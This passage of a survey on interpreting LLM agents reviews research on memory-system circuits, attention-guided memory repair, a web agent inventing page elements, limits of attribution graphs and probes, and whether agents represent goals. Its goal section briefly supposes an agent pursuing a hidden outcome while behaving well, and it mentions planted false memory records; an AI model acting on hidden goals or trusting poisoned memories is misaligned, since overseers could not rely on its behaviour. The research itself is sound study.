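| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest Qwen model, the manage circuit has a detectable effect, but the effects of the write and read circuits are statistically indistinguishable from zero. At 4 billion parameters, all three have clear effects. The circuits emerge in the same order in Gemma 3. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory even when they can't yet reliably extract or use the facts in it. They suggest that choosing among four actions is easier than producing open-ended content.

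The order holds across two model families, but the measurements don't fully support the conclusion. The 0.6-billion-parameter model still recalled 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions correctly, so something inside it extracts and uses facts. Ten feed-forward features don't account for this, but attention heads or a larger set of features could. The researchers tried larger sets only in the bigger models. The write test measures only the word that follows "User", usually a verb, so it provides little evidence about how the model picks out the fact itself.

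A second memory system, A-MEM, was an exception. It stores each note with keywords, tags and links to related notes, and its write call starts with a keyword instead of a sentence. This call already had a sizeable causal gap in the smallest model. Evidently, a small model can have a detectable circuit for content if the output format is strict enough. Mao and colleagues claim the order only for mem0.

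The choice of transcoder also affects the numbers. The researchers used a sparser type for the 0.6- and 14-billion-parameter models than for the other two. When they switched between two types in Gemma 3 4B, the gaps fell by 17% to 33%. That drop is far too small to explain the near-zero values in the smallest model, but it makes small differences between model sizes hard to interpret.

A model with a working manage circuit can still make bad decisions, as the car example shows. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) tests memory systems by their behaviour. The proportion of correct choices between creating, updating and reinforcing a fact fell from 37% on the easiest level to 10% on the hardest.

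The developers of mem0 have since removed the decision. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwrites sometimes erased key information, so the new version makes a single call that only adds facts. Old and new facts are now both stored, and Mem0 relies on search ranking to bring up the current one. If both reach the prompt, the model has to choose between them, and competing values sharply lowered accuracy in Liu's secret-code tests. Removing the manage call may therefore move some errors to the read call.

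### What the circuits look like in larger models

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the manage circuit has two parts. Features in layers 13 to 18 respond to the content of the facts, whichever action the model chooses. Features in layers 19 to 28 differ by action. One feature in layer 28 was prominent in 92% of the held-out graphs in which the model chose UPDATE, and 73% of the graphs in which it was prominent were UPDATE cases.

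The write circuit has three stages. When the user says "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii", features in layer 22 respond to the first-person subject and features in layer 28 respond to "planning". Both sets feed into a group of features around layer 34, which respond to many kinds of content. These labels are based on the texts that most activate each feature, and six of them passed a check on held-out graphs.

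The write gap is largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, apparently in part because larger models spread the circuit over more features. Mao and colleagues tested this by zeroing more features. In the 4-billion-parameter model, zeroing 100 features had about the same effect as zeroing ten (0.721 and 0.697), but the gap rose from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.351 to 0.410 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Zeroing 100 features removes only part of the difference between models, since the 8-billion-parameter model's gap is still about half that of the 4-billion-parameter model. The circuit may be spread over even more features, or other features may compensate for the zeroed ones.

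### Features that writing and reading share

The group around layer 34 also appears in the read circuit, and Mao and colleagues call it a hub. They found similar groups at layer 35 of the 4-billion-parameter model and layers 38 to 39 of the 14-billion-parameter model, but none in the smallest model. Zeroing the hub at layer 34 lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as zeroing a random feature in that layer. The overlap between the circuits is still modest. In the 8-billion-parameter model, write and read share 6 of their 30 most recurrent features, while write and manage share 3.

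To find out what information the hub holds, the researchers copied the activations of its ten main features from one read prompt into an unrelated one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this changed 110 of 200 answers, while copying other features from the same layers changed none. No answer changed to the source prompt's answer. Mao and colleagues infer that the hub holds information about how the model is using its context rather than the answer itself. But the same pattern might appear if the mismatched activations simply disrupted the computation. The transplant changed no answers in the 4-billion-parameter model and only 10 in the largest, so the inference rests mostly on one model.

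A steering experiment gives a better idea of the hub's role. The researchers asked 200 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and supplied a stored memory with the correct answer, a wrong answer or no memory at all. They computed a direction from the hub's activations in the three cases:

d = ½(z_correct + z_wrong) − z_none

They then added or subtracted multiples of d on the prompts with the wrong memory. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding d shifted the model towards the memory's answer, and subtracting it shifted the model back towards its own knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only subtracting d had a clear effect. In the 4-billion-parameter model, both adding and subtracting d made the memory's answer less likely.

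Mao and colleagues describe the hub as "recruited, not created". This is partly true by design, because the memory software only sends prompts to a finished model and can't create new features. The more interesting claim is that the model uses the same features for any facts in its context, whether or not they come from a memory system. Two results support this. One hub feature ranked among the top five in all three of A-MEM's calls. When the researchers supplied the same facts as ordinary text, without calling them memories, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the memory direction. Directions from two halves of the memory data had a similarity of 0.94, roughly the highest value one could expect.

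The paper also claims that memory prompts use their own direction within the hub, but the evidence for this is weaker. On memory prompts, steering along the memory direction changed the preference for the memory's answer by −2.30 on a logarithmic scale, while the direction from ordinary text changed it by only +0.32 on ordinary prompts. But the paper lists a strength of +1 for both tests, and in the earlier experiment that strength moved the same model by +0.10, the opposite way from the memory result. The paper interprets −2.30 as the effect of weakening the direction, so there may be a sign error. Until someone resolves this, the numbers don't establish a separate direction for memory.

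Other work makes a general mechanism plausible. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes a single direction that shifts several models with no memory system, including Qwen3-8B, between using facts in the context and facts stored in the weights. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cautions that finding such a control does not show whether an unedited model uses it to choose between the two.

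### Which call caused the wrong answer?

A developer who sees a wrong answer needs to know which call to fix, and Mao and colleagues used their circuits to guess. They collected 193 wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter system: 76 in which the model never stored the fact, 38 in which a manage decision damaged it, and 79 in which the fact was in the store but the answer was still wrong. For each wrong answer, they repeated the final read call three times, each time zeroing 30 features typical of one kind of call. They blamed the kind of call whose features, when zeroed, lowered the probability of the answer most.

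This method named the right call in 76.2% of cases, without any labelled examples. A DeepSeek model that read the whole log was right in 73.1% of cases, and a probe trained on labelled failures was right in 67.4%. Always guessing "read" would be right in 41%. The method beat the DeepSeek model by six cases out of 193, too few to show that circuits work better than reading the log. The method's accuracy fell to 57.1% with the 4-billion-parameter model, to 70.4% with the 14-billion-parameter one, and to between 65% and 75% when the software retrieved more or fewer than five facts.

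It isn't obvious why the method works, because the write call is over by the time of the read call, and zeroing "write" features can't reveal what happened in it. The model probably relies on different features when the prompt lacks the needed fact than when the prompt contains it. If so, the method detects what the prompt contains.

The method also has no category for a failed search. If the embedding search doesn't return a stored fact, the method counts this as a read failure, although the language model never saw the fact. Such cases may be common. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that remembers images and text. They replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the final answer recovered. Of the 394 failures they could trace, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and 38% in answering. The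 shares depend heavily on the questions, though. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), where some memories conflict with other evidence, 61% to 62% of the errors in mem0, A-MEM and a third system came after the software had retrieved the right memory.

Several of the study's simplifications also affect diagnosis. The researchers traced the circuits on short prompts that the model had handled correctly, then applied them to failures. They also held attention patterns fixed, so the circuits don't show how the model chooses among retrieved facts.

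Methods that use only text can also miss errors, because a false record looks like good evidence. When Jiang and colleagues planted wrong values in stored records, the model quoted the false record in 97% of the resulting wrong answers. When the model had to check its answer without knowing it was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases. A circuit-based method would be most useful here, but Mao and colleagues did not test theirs on planted errors.

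Finding the exact faulty operation is harder than choosing among three calls. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation of a memory system as a graph and had GPT-5.4 search it for the earliest decisive mistake. Even when given the correct answer, GPT-5.4 found the faulty operation in only 59% of mem0's failures and 38% of failures across four systems.

### Why stronger features don't mean better memory

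If the write and read features carry the facts, strengthening these features might improve the system. Mao and colleagues multiplied the features by factors of two to ten while the full system ran. The table shows the percentage of facts the system recalled.

| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 21.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.8 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 21.8 | 86.6 |
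| Qwen3 8B | 90.0 | 24.0 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 92.2 | 96.8 | 92.2 | 79.4 | 96.4 |

Only the 8-billion-parameter model behaved as expected. Zeroing the features destroyed its recall, and strengthening them improved it a little. In the 4-billion-parameter model, scaling the features by a factor of five ruined recall, but a factor of ten slightly improved it, which is hard to explain if the features simply carry the facts. In the largest model, removing the features improved recall. The researchers therefore recommend using the circuits for diagnosis but not for repair.

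A memory can also be stored as a change to the model's activations. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, recorded how a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changed a model's late-layer activations, then added that change back in a later conversation. The two Qwen3.5 models in the study used such facts properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. When the change was added more strongly, they often just repeated "Pepper". Jumle argues that attention works out what a fact implies for each new question, whereas a stored change is a fixed average of those effects.

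Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian, carried over somewhat better, but a dislike could turn into its opposite. Storing "I can't stand jazz music" pushed the model towards recommending jazz unless Jumle computed the stored change by subtracting the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan." Without that subtraction, the change mostly contained the topic of jazz. Giving a model its memories as text in the prompt remains much safer.

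### Using attention to repair stored memories

Reading a model's internals can also help to improve that text. The tests by Hong and colleagues on household agents, with their misleading microwave record and overlooked bread step, were the basis for an automatic method of repairing such records. Before each action, the software measures how strongly the five best retrieval heads attend to each step of the record:

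score = prompt length × average attention on the step

Multiplying by the prompt length offsets the effect of attention being spread over more tokens as the run grows. Deleting the top-scoring fifth of the steps hurt performance much more than deleting the bottom fifth, so the score gives some information about which steps the agent needs.

After a failed task, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the run with the record, finds the first wrong action and identifies the step that should have prevented it. A second call to Gemini receives the attention scores for that action and chooses a repair:

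- If the heads attended to the right step, it corrects misleading wording there.
- If they missed the right step, it makes that step more prominent.
- If they attended to irrelevant steps, it rewrites those as well. In one run, the agent should have picked up a bar of soap but went to the sink, and its heads had attended most to a step about going to the sink.

After a successful task, Gemini shortens or deletes redundant steps that the heads hardly attended to. The software then repeats the task with the new record and keeps the change only if the result improves or, for shortened records, the agent still succeeds.

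Hong and colleagues repaired the records on training tasks and tested them on new tasks from ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). The baseline agents had either no memory, a fixed example, general workflows extracted from past runs, a "cheatsheet" that Gemini kept up to date, or the unrepaired records. The table shows average rewards out of 100.

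| Agent and test | No memory | Fixed example | Workflows | Cheatsheet | Unrepaired records | Repair without attention stage | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, household | 42 | 46 | 64 | 52 | 71 | 78 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 30 | 29 | 50 | 64 | 68 | 68 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shopping | 57 | 60 | 56 | 54 | 51 | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 26 | 37 | 48 |
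| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 27 | 35 | 52 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shopping | 33 | 52 | 42 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 63 |

The full method came first in every test and raised the reward by 8 to 22 points compared with the unrepaired records. On the household tasks with Qwen, its largest advantage over workflows was on records with irrelevant steps that had distracted the agent. Workflows did better where the record's wording was misleading, a problem that Gemini can find by reading the text.

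It is less certain how much of the gain comes from attention. The version without the attention stage lacks both the scores and the whole second call to Gemini. For the science tasks, the prompt for that call also asks for a note telling the agent what it "MUST" do, which might help even without the scores. A fairer control would keep the second call and give it scores from a different run.

A step can also matter to the agent even if it gets little attention from the five heads. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that the retrieval heads it detected match words from the question and miss evidence that shares no words with it. Hong and colleagues select their heads differently, but if their heads have the same weakness, their method could delete a step that the agent was using through other heads. Repeating the task guards against this only for the training task, and a later task may need the deleted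 step.

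## Why is a whole run harder to explain than one output?

Most work so far explains one output at a time, such as a rhyme, a tool call or a command to update a memory. An agent's run can contain hundreds of outputs, and each depends on text added by earlier outputs and outside software. Aghzal and colleagues argue that circuit analysis relies on three assumptions that usually hold for a single output but often fail for a run.

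### One shopping task, three failed assumptions

In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The prompt listed every possible action on the page, and a sensible choice was to click the "Shop" link. Instead, the agent tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a nonexistent search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword".

Researchers usually assume that a few components and input positions cause an output, an assumption Aghzal and colleagues call localizability. It holds for "The keys to the cabinet are", where "keys" makes the verb plural. In the CarMax run, the invented box could come from the request, the list of actions, the description of the page or the record of earlier steps, so no single word is an obvious candidate for patching.

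Circuit methods also assume stationarity, meaning that comparable inputs exist at each step. Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. After the CarMax agent clicks a link, it gets a new page, a new list and a longer history, so its next step has no close match in another run. The cause of a failure may also come several steps before the failure is visible. Another agent had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com, but it searched Google and ended up on Wikipedia, so the run went wrong even though each action was valid.

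The remaining assumption is that everything relevant happens inside the model. This is false if, for example, CarMax removes the "Shop" link just before the agent's click arrives.

### A web agent that invents page elements

This agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, invented page elements in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions across 300 episodes on live websites. In these cases, the logit lens showed the later layers' predictions converging on generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one. The model seems to have selected a general approach and then written a plausible label for it, regardless of what the page contained.

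To find the components responsible, the researchers multiplied the output of one feed-forward layer at a time by ten. This turned valid actions into invalid ones, but these errors differed from the ones the model makes naturally. At layer 15, for example, a real label became "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros, whereas the natural errors were well-formed labels for things that did not exist. Breaking a behaviour this way therefore gives little evidence of what normally causes it.

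They then tripled the output of selected attention heads and halved that of selected feed-forward layers, to see whether this would repair the errors.

| Attention heads tripled | Feed-forward layers halved | Invalid actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads in layer 22 | 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27 | 22 to 24 | 5.9% | 21.7% |
| Ten heads with the largest causal effect | 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
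| Ten heads whose attention differed most between valid and invalid actions | 22 to 24 | 6.3% | 2.5% |

Valid actions are about twice as common as invalid ones, so even the best setting would prevent only about 1.3 errors per 100 actions. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. That is plausible, but a small circuit might still exist that tripling a head's output is too crude to repair, because it strengthens everything the head writes, including things unrelated to the error.

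The researchers ran a patching experiment to find which part of the prompt mattered. In cases where the model began the invented label with "Search", they added random noise to one part of the prompt and measured the probability of that word. The probability was 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.33 with noise on the list of actions. The list therefore influences the error, but it is probably much longer than the task description, so adding noise to it may have destroyed more information.

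Restoring the original residual stream at layer 27 recovered 0.36 of the probability, while restoring only an attention or feed-forward output recovered at most 0.08. The larger figure is less informative than it looks because layer 27 is the last layer, so restoring it probably just puts back a finished prediction. The experiment also leaves open the main question of which property of the list matters. It could be one entry, the format, the length or the lack of a search box.

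Steering worked far better than changing components, but as with the tool-call vector, the behavior is easier to control than to explain. The vector that fixed 85% of the errors acted at layer 17, as the model began to name the element. It fixed 58% when the actions were in a numbered list instead of JSON, a structured data format. Both samples were small, as these percentages match 35 of 41 errors and 18 of 31. At twice its best strength, the vector fixed no errors and broke 97% of the valid actions.

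In 2026, Gong and colleagues tested their tool-call vector in long customer-service conversations, and Mao and colleagues traced circuits for the calls that write, manage and read an agent's memory. These studies make Aghzal and colleagues' claim that interpretability work on agents is "almost entirely absent from the literature" too strong for 2026. The claim holds up better for whole runs. The two studies explain one decision or one call, and neither they nor the web-agent case traces a cause from an early step, through the outside software, to a later step.

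### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs are the most detailed way to explain a single output, but they treat each head's attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case that resembles an agent's choice from a list. Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when World War II ended and given the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it answers "(B)". The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the model does this by directing attention. The researchers later found three features that respond to the correct option and affect the answer, but only by a manual search.

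An attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features:

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j w_ij

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the position that attends, b_j is the activation of feature j at the position it might attend to, and w_ij measures how strongly the head matches the two features. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the important pair would be "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to explain attention in terms of such interactions.

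The number of feature pairs makes attention heads hard to analyze. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* makes the analysis more manageable by splitting the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable components. In large language models, the method found components for categories of meaning and for binding, which tracks what belongs with what.

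Another approach is to retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a test on Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens, in which about 0.4% of the attention pattern remained active. The sparse model scored 91.9% on finding a hidden sentence and 92.2% on finding a hidden passkey, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for an ordinary model given the same extra training data. These scores show that the sparse model still works, but they don't measure whether people can explain it. An explanation of the retrained model may also not apply to the original. The researchers describe contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

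Reconstruction error can hide as much as frozen attention does. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the text was so unusual. Logs full of page markup and file paths could cause similar trouble. Newer transcoders, such as those in *Cross-Layer TopK*, reduce these errors but do not remove them.

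Graphs also show only active features, but a model may act as it does because something has switched a feature off. An agent's failure to check a file is probably one such case. The usual remedy is to compare two similar prompts and include in the graph any feature that is active in either, but similar prompts are hard to find in a run.

Graph size adds to these problems. About 100 features are active at each token, so a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 feature nodes and up to 2 million links between them. A 10,000-token prompt, which is ordinary for an agent, would have a million nodes and up to 500 billion links. After pruning nine tenths of the nodes, the graph would still have 100,000 and would explain only one token of one action.

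### Can software do the labelling?

People cannot label that many nodes by hand. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 design its own experiments to explain the components of six published circuits. It averaged 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often agreed with the published ones. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well.

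Agreement with published work was a poor test, because the model seems to have remembered at least one of the circuits from its training data and could guess others from superficial clues. The published labels were also not always right. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Researchers should therefore be careful about applying such labels to agent logs.

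### Features and directions that do not carry over

Most sparse autoencoders learn their features from ordinary text, which may contain few examples of the concepts an agent needs, such as "this step is finished" or "that command failed". When Aghzal and colleagues applied a ready-made autoencoder with 131,072 features to their web agent, the ten features that differed most between valid and invalid actions mostly made unrelated words more likely.

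This is weak evidence that the concepts are missing. The researchers examined only the last layer, where features may relate more to the next word than to strategy, and judged each feature by the word it promoted most. Transcoders not made for memory software were good enough to find memory circuits in Qwen3. Aghzal and colleagues recommend training autoencoders on agent runs but did not test this.

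Even a direction that works well at first may change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied directions that separate factual from non-factual statements. Information that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could end up on the non-factual side, and vice versa. General knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed on the same side. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

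A probe trained on first messages could therefore give wrong answers later in a run about the very topics being discussed. One remedy is to train a separate probe for each step, as some of the work below does. This needs far more data and gives up the idea that a single direction means the same thing throughout the run.

### Several circuits for the same answer

Even if a researcher overcomes these obstacles and finds a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, another circuit may reproduce it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the data fit more than one value equally well, and explanations can be non-identifiable too.

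A small example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

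A network's output cannot show which of the two methods it uses, and its internal values may not either, even though the methods need different intermediate results. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

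The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed a test in which they changed the intermediate values and checked the output. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, so a language model, which learns many, may allow fewer interpretations.

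Language models are too large for researchers to count all the alternatives, but they can count those within a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba".

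Yavuz next tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. A paper that reported only one of them would have given a causal result but not a complete explanation. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

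The same work exposes a weakness in the standard control of comparing selected neurons with random ones. On questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed to answer correctly, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular capital. Mao and colleagues also compared their memory features with random ones, so swapping in values from other prompts of the same kind would be a useful further check.

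Researchers disagree about how much these alternative circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, a researcher can pick any of them. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits changed with defensible choices of analysis and were not interchangeable. Any ambiguity multiplies across the steps of a run. If each of ten steps had three equally good circuits, there would be 3^10, or 59,049, combined explanations.

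Lin and Liu propose that a paper making a causal claim name its strategy, list the assumptions that would rule out such alternatives, test at least one assumption and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not switch on a path the model normally leaves unused. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which researchers produced the expected behaviour by changing the expected direction, then produced the same behaviour by changing a direction at right angles to it. These disclosures would show readers which alternatives the researchers had checked, although other circuits might still explain the behaviour.

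### Why two runs rarely stay comparable

A language model usually samples each token from its probabilities, so the same agent can act differently on the same task. Small differences build up. If two runs had a 95% chance of agreeing at each step, they would have only a 36% chance of agreeing for 20 steps in a row.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs of runs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen and rerunning the agent. Only 38% of these deletions led the agent to invent an element, so the method often failed to produce the contrast that patching needs. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs in 28% of cases, and the pages in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

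In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) ran into the same problem when they had open models rewrite the agent's side of recorded conversations. They kept a passage for analysis only if all the steps leading to it survived. In ConFETTI, whose conversations average 17 turns, Llama 3.1 8B preserved 291 of 493 passages. In τ-bench, whose conversations average 27 turns, it preserved 398 of 3,099.

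Researchers have two main ways around this. They can replay a fixed log and change one thing in it, as Mehta and Datta did with an agent's plan. This keeps the inputs comparable, but the log no longer shows what the agent would have done next. Or they can let the agent continue many times from the same point and compare the averages, as in the resampling of written reasoning. This captures later consequences, but it requires an environment that the researchers can reset, such as a text game. A live shop may not allow this.

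### Following a claim back through a conversation

Tang and colleagues developed Tokengeist to find which earlier turns in a recorded conversation a statement depends on. In one example, an airline agent promises that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary attribution method, which scores all earlier turns at once, picks the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the promise to an earlier turn in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. It then traces that decision to the customer's mention of a health problem and a booking record that lists the insurance, and traces the record to the user ID that the customer gave at the start.

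The method repeats a simple procedure:

1. Score every earlier sentence by how much it influenced the statement, for example by averaging attention over all heads and layers. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and the three highest-scoring turns go forward.
2. If one of these turns comes from the user or the system instructions, stop there, because its content came from outside.
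3. If it is a tool result, go to the agent's turn that made the call.
4. If it is one of the agent's own turns, score that turn's sources in the same way, up to eight levels back.

The software then removes links that score below 85% of the strongest link's score from the same turn. In the worst case, the number of scoring calls triples at every level, although the software does not process the same turn twice.

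Tokengeist used attention-based scoring to raise the share of original sources found in τ-bench from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models. The table compares attention with a method that uses only text similarity. The attention figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, and link accuracy is an F1 score.

| Scoring method on τ-bench | Original sources found | Link accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one pass | 16.0% | 20.6% |
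| Attention, repeated | 88.5% | 55.0% |
| Text similarity, one pass | 39.8% | 10.3% |
| Text similarity, repeated | 76.5% | 14.7% |

Text similarity finds most of the original sources without reading any activations, so the high recall comes mainly from the repeated tracing. Attention helps much more with the steps in between.

None of this shows what caused the agent's statement. The τ-bench conversations came from GPT-4.1, and the attention came from smaller models reading them afterwards. Language models produced the reference answers, and people only partly checked them. Tang and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with these answers, not with the model's internal causes. The method is more useful for choosing which turns to test. In the airline example, a researcher with access to the model could patch the turn about eligibility instead of searching all 27 earlier turns.

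### Scoring each step by where it leads

An agent can fail a task after many good steps, so the final result is a poor label for any one of them. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, judged each step by what tended to follow it. They let the agent continue from that point N times and averaged the final rewards:

r_t = (R_1 + … + R_N) / N

To turn this number into a label, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with known ones. For example, suppose a step has an average reward of 0.8, and there are 19 known successful steps and 19 known failing ones. If 12 of the successful steps scored 0.8 or less, the step gets a p-value of (12 + 1) / 20 = 0.65 for success. If none of the failing steps scored 0.8 or more, it gets (0 + 1) / 20 = 0.05 for failure. With a threshold of 0.1, the step is consistent with success but not with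 failure, so the method labels it successful. If new steps resemble the known ones, the method mislabels at most 10% of successful steps as failures and at most 10% of failing steps as successes.

Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two text environments, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, and trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step. In ScienceWorld, the probes for four layers labelled 83% to 100% of steps correctly on familiar tasks. On new kinds of task, accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, apart from one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, it ranged from 60% to 95%.

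These results probably overstate how well the probes track an agent's progress. Accuracy was highest at the second step, when the agent had barely started, which suggests that the probes partly recognise the tasks this agent usually solves. The labelling rule also excludes ambiguous steps, those that fit both groups or neither. The test sets seem to have been small too, since all the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 test steps. A fairer test would compare good and bad steps from the same task.

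The researchers also used the directions to steer the agent, by making a single change at the third step. This raised ScienceWorld performance by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for sampling several answers and keeping the best, and 6.8% for further training on preferred answers. In one run, the unsteered agent continued as if it had a thermometer it had never picked up, while the steered agent followed the instructions in order and finished the task. The paper gives no result for a random vector of the same size, so it is unclear how much of this small gain comes from the direction itself.

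## Do agents represent goals, and can the representation be found?

Kaur and colleagues' probes gave some indication of whether an agent would succeed, but not of what outcome it was pursuing. "Goal" can mean three things here. Suppose a user asks a household agent to heat a mug and put it on the table. The stated goal is that request in the prompt. The inferred goal is the outcome that best explains the agent's actions to an observer. A goal representation is an internal state that specifies an outcome and causes the agent to choose actions that lead to it.

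An agent can behave as if it had a goal without representing one. It might have learned rules, such as going to the microwave whenever it holds a mug and the prompt contains the word "heat". An observer would reasonably infer that the agent's goal is a hot mug on the table, although no state inside the model specifies that outcome. An agent might also represent an outcome that differs from the request, the possibility that most concerns safety researchers.

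### Four tests for a goal representation

An internal state is a good candidate for a goal representation if it passes four tests:

- Researchers can read the outcome from it, more accurately than they could from the prompt or the agent's surroundings alone.
- It persists from step to step, and it stays much the same when the user words the request differently.
- Changing it makes the agent pursue a different outcome competently, for example by finding a way around an obstacle.
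- It separates the end from the means. If an agent needs a key only to open a door, removing the door should stop it from fetching the key but leave the state for its destination unchanged.

The most informative test is competent redirection, in which changing the representation makes the agent pursue a different goal competently. A steering vector can make one action more likely, or worsen the agent's performance, without giving the agent a new goal. For example, Gong and colleagues' vector makes a model call a tool but does not give it a goal for using the tool. Persistence is a less decisive test, because the request stays in the prompt and a model could work out its goal again at every step.

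Philosophers have used similar criteria to decide what a mental state is about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two kinds of principle common in their theories. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Under use principles, it represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Probes test for information, and interventions test for use. Chalmers notes that most philosophers doubt that either kind of principle is enough by itself, which is a good reason to require both kinds of evidence that an agent represents a goal.

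### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, the obvious alternative to looking for a representation of it. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it, and an agent with an undesirable goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes the problem precise by assuming that an agent has an internal model of cause and effect and chooses the action with the best expected result under that model. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each one works. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The table shows the success rates under two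 internal models that both fit everything the AI has done and seen so far.

| Internal model | Treatment | Ordinary patients | Patients on the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 40% | 20% |
| First | B | 60% | 80% |
| Second | A | 40% | 80% |
| Second | B | 60% | 40% |

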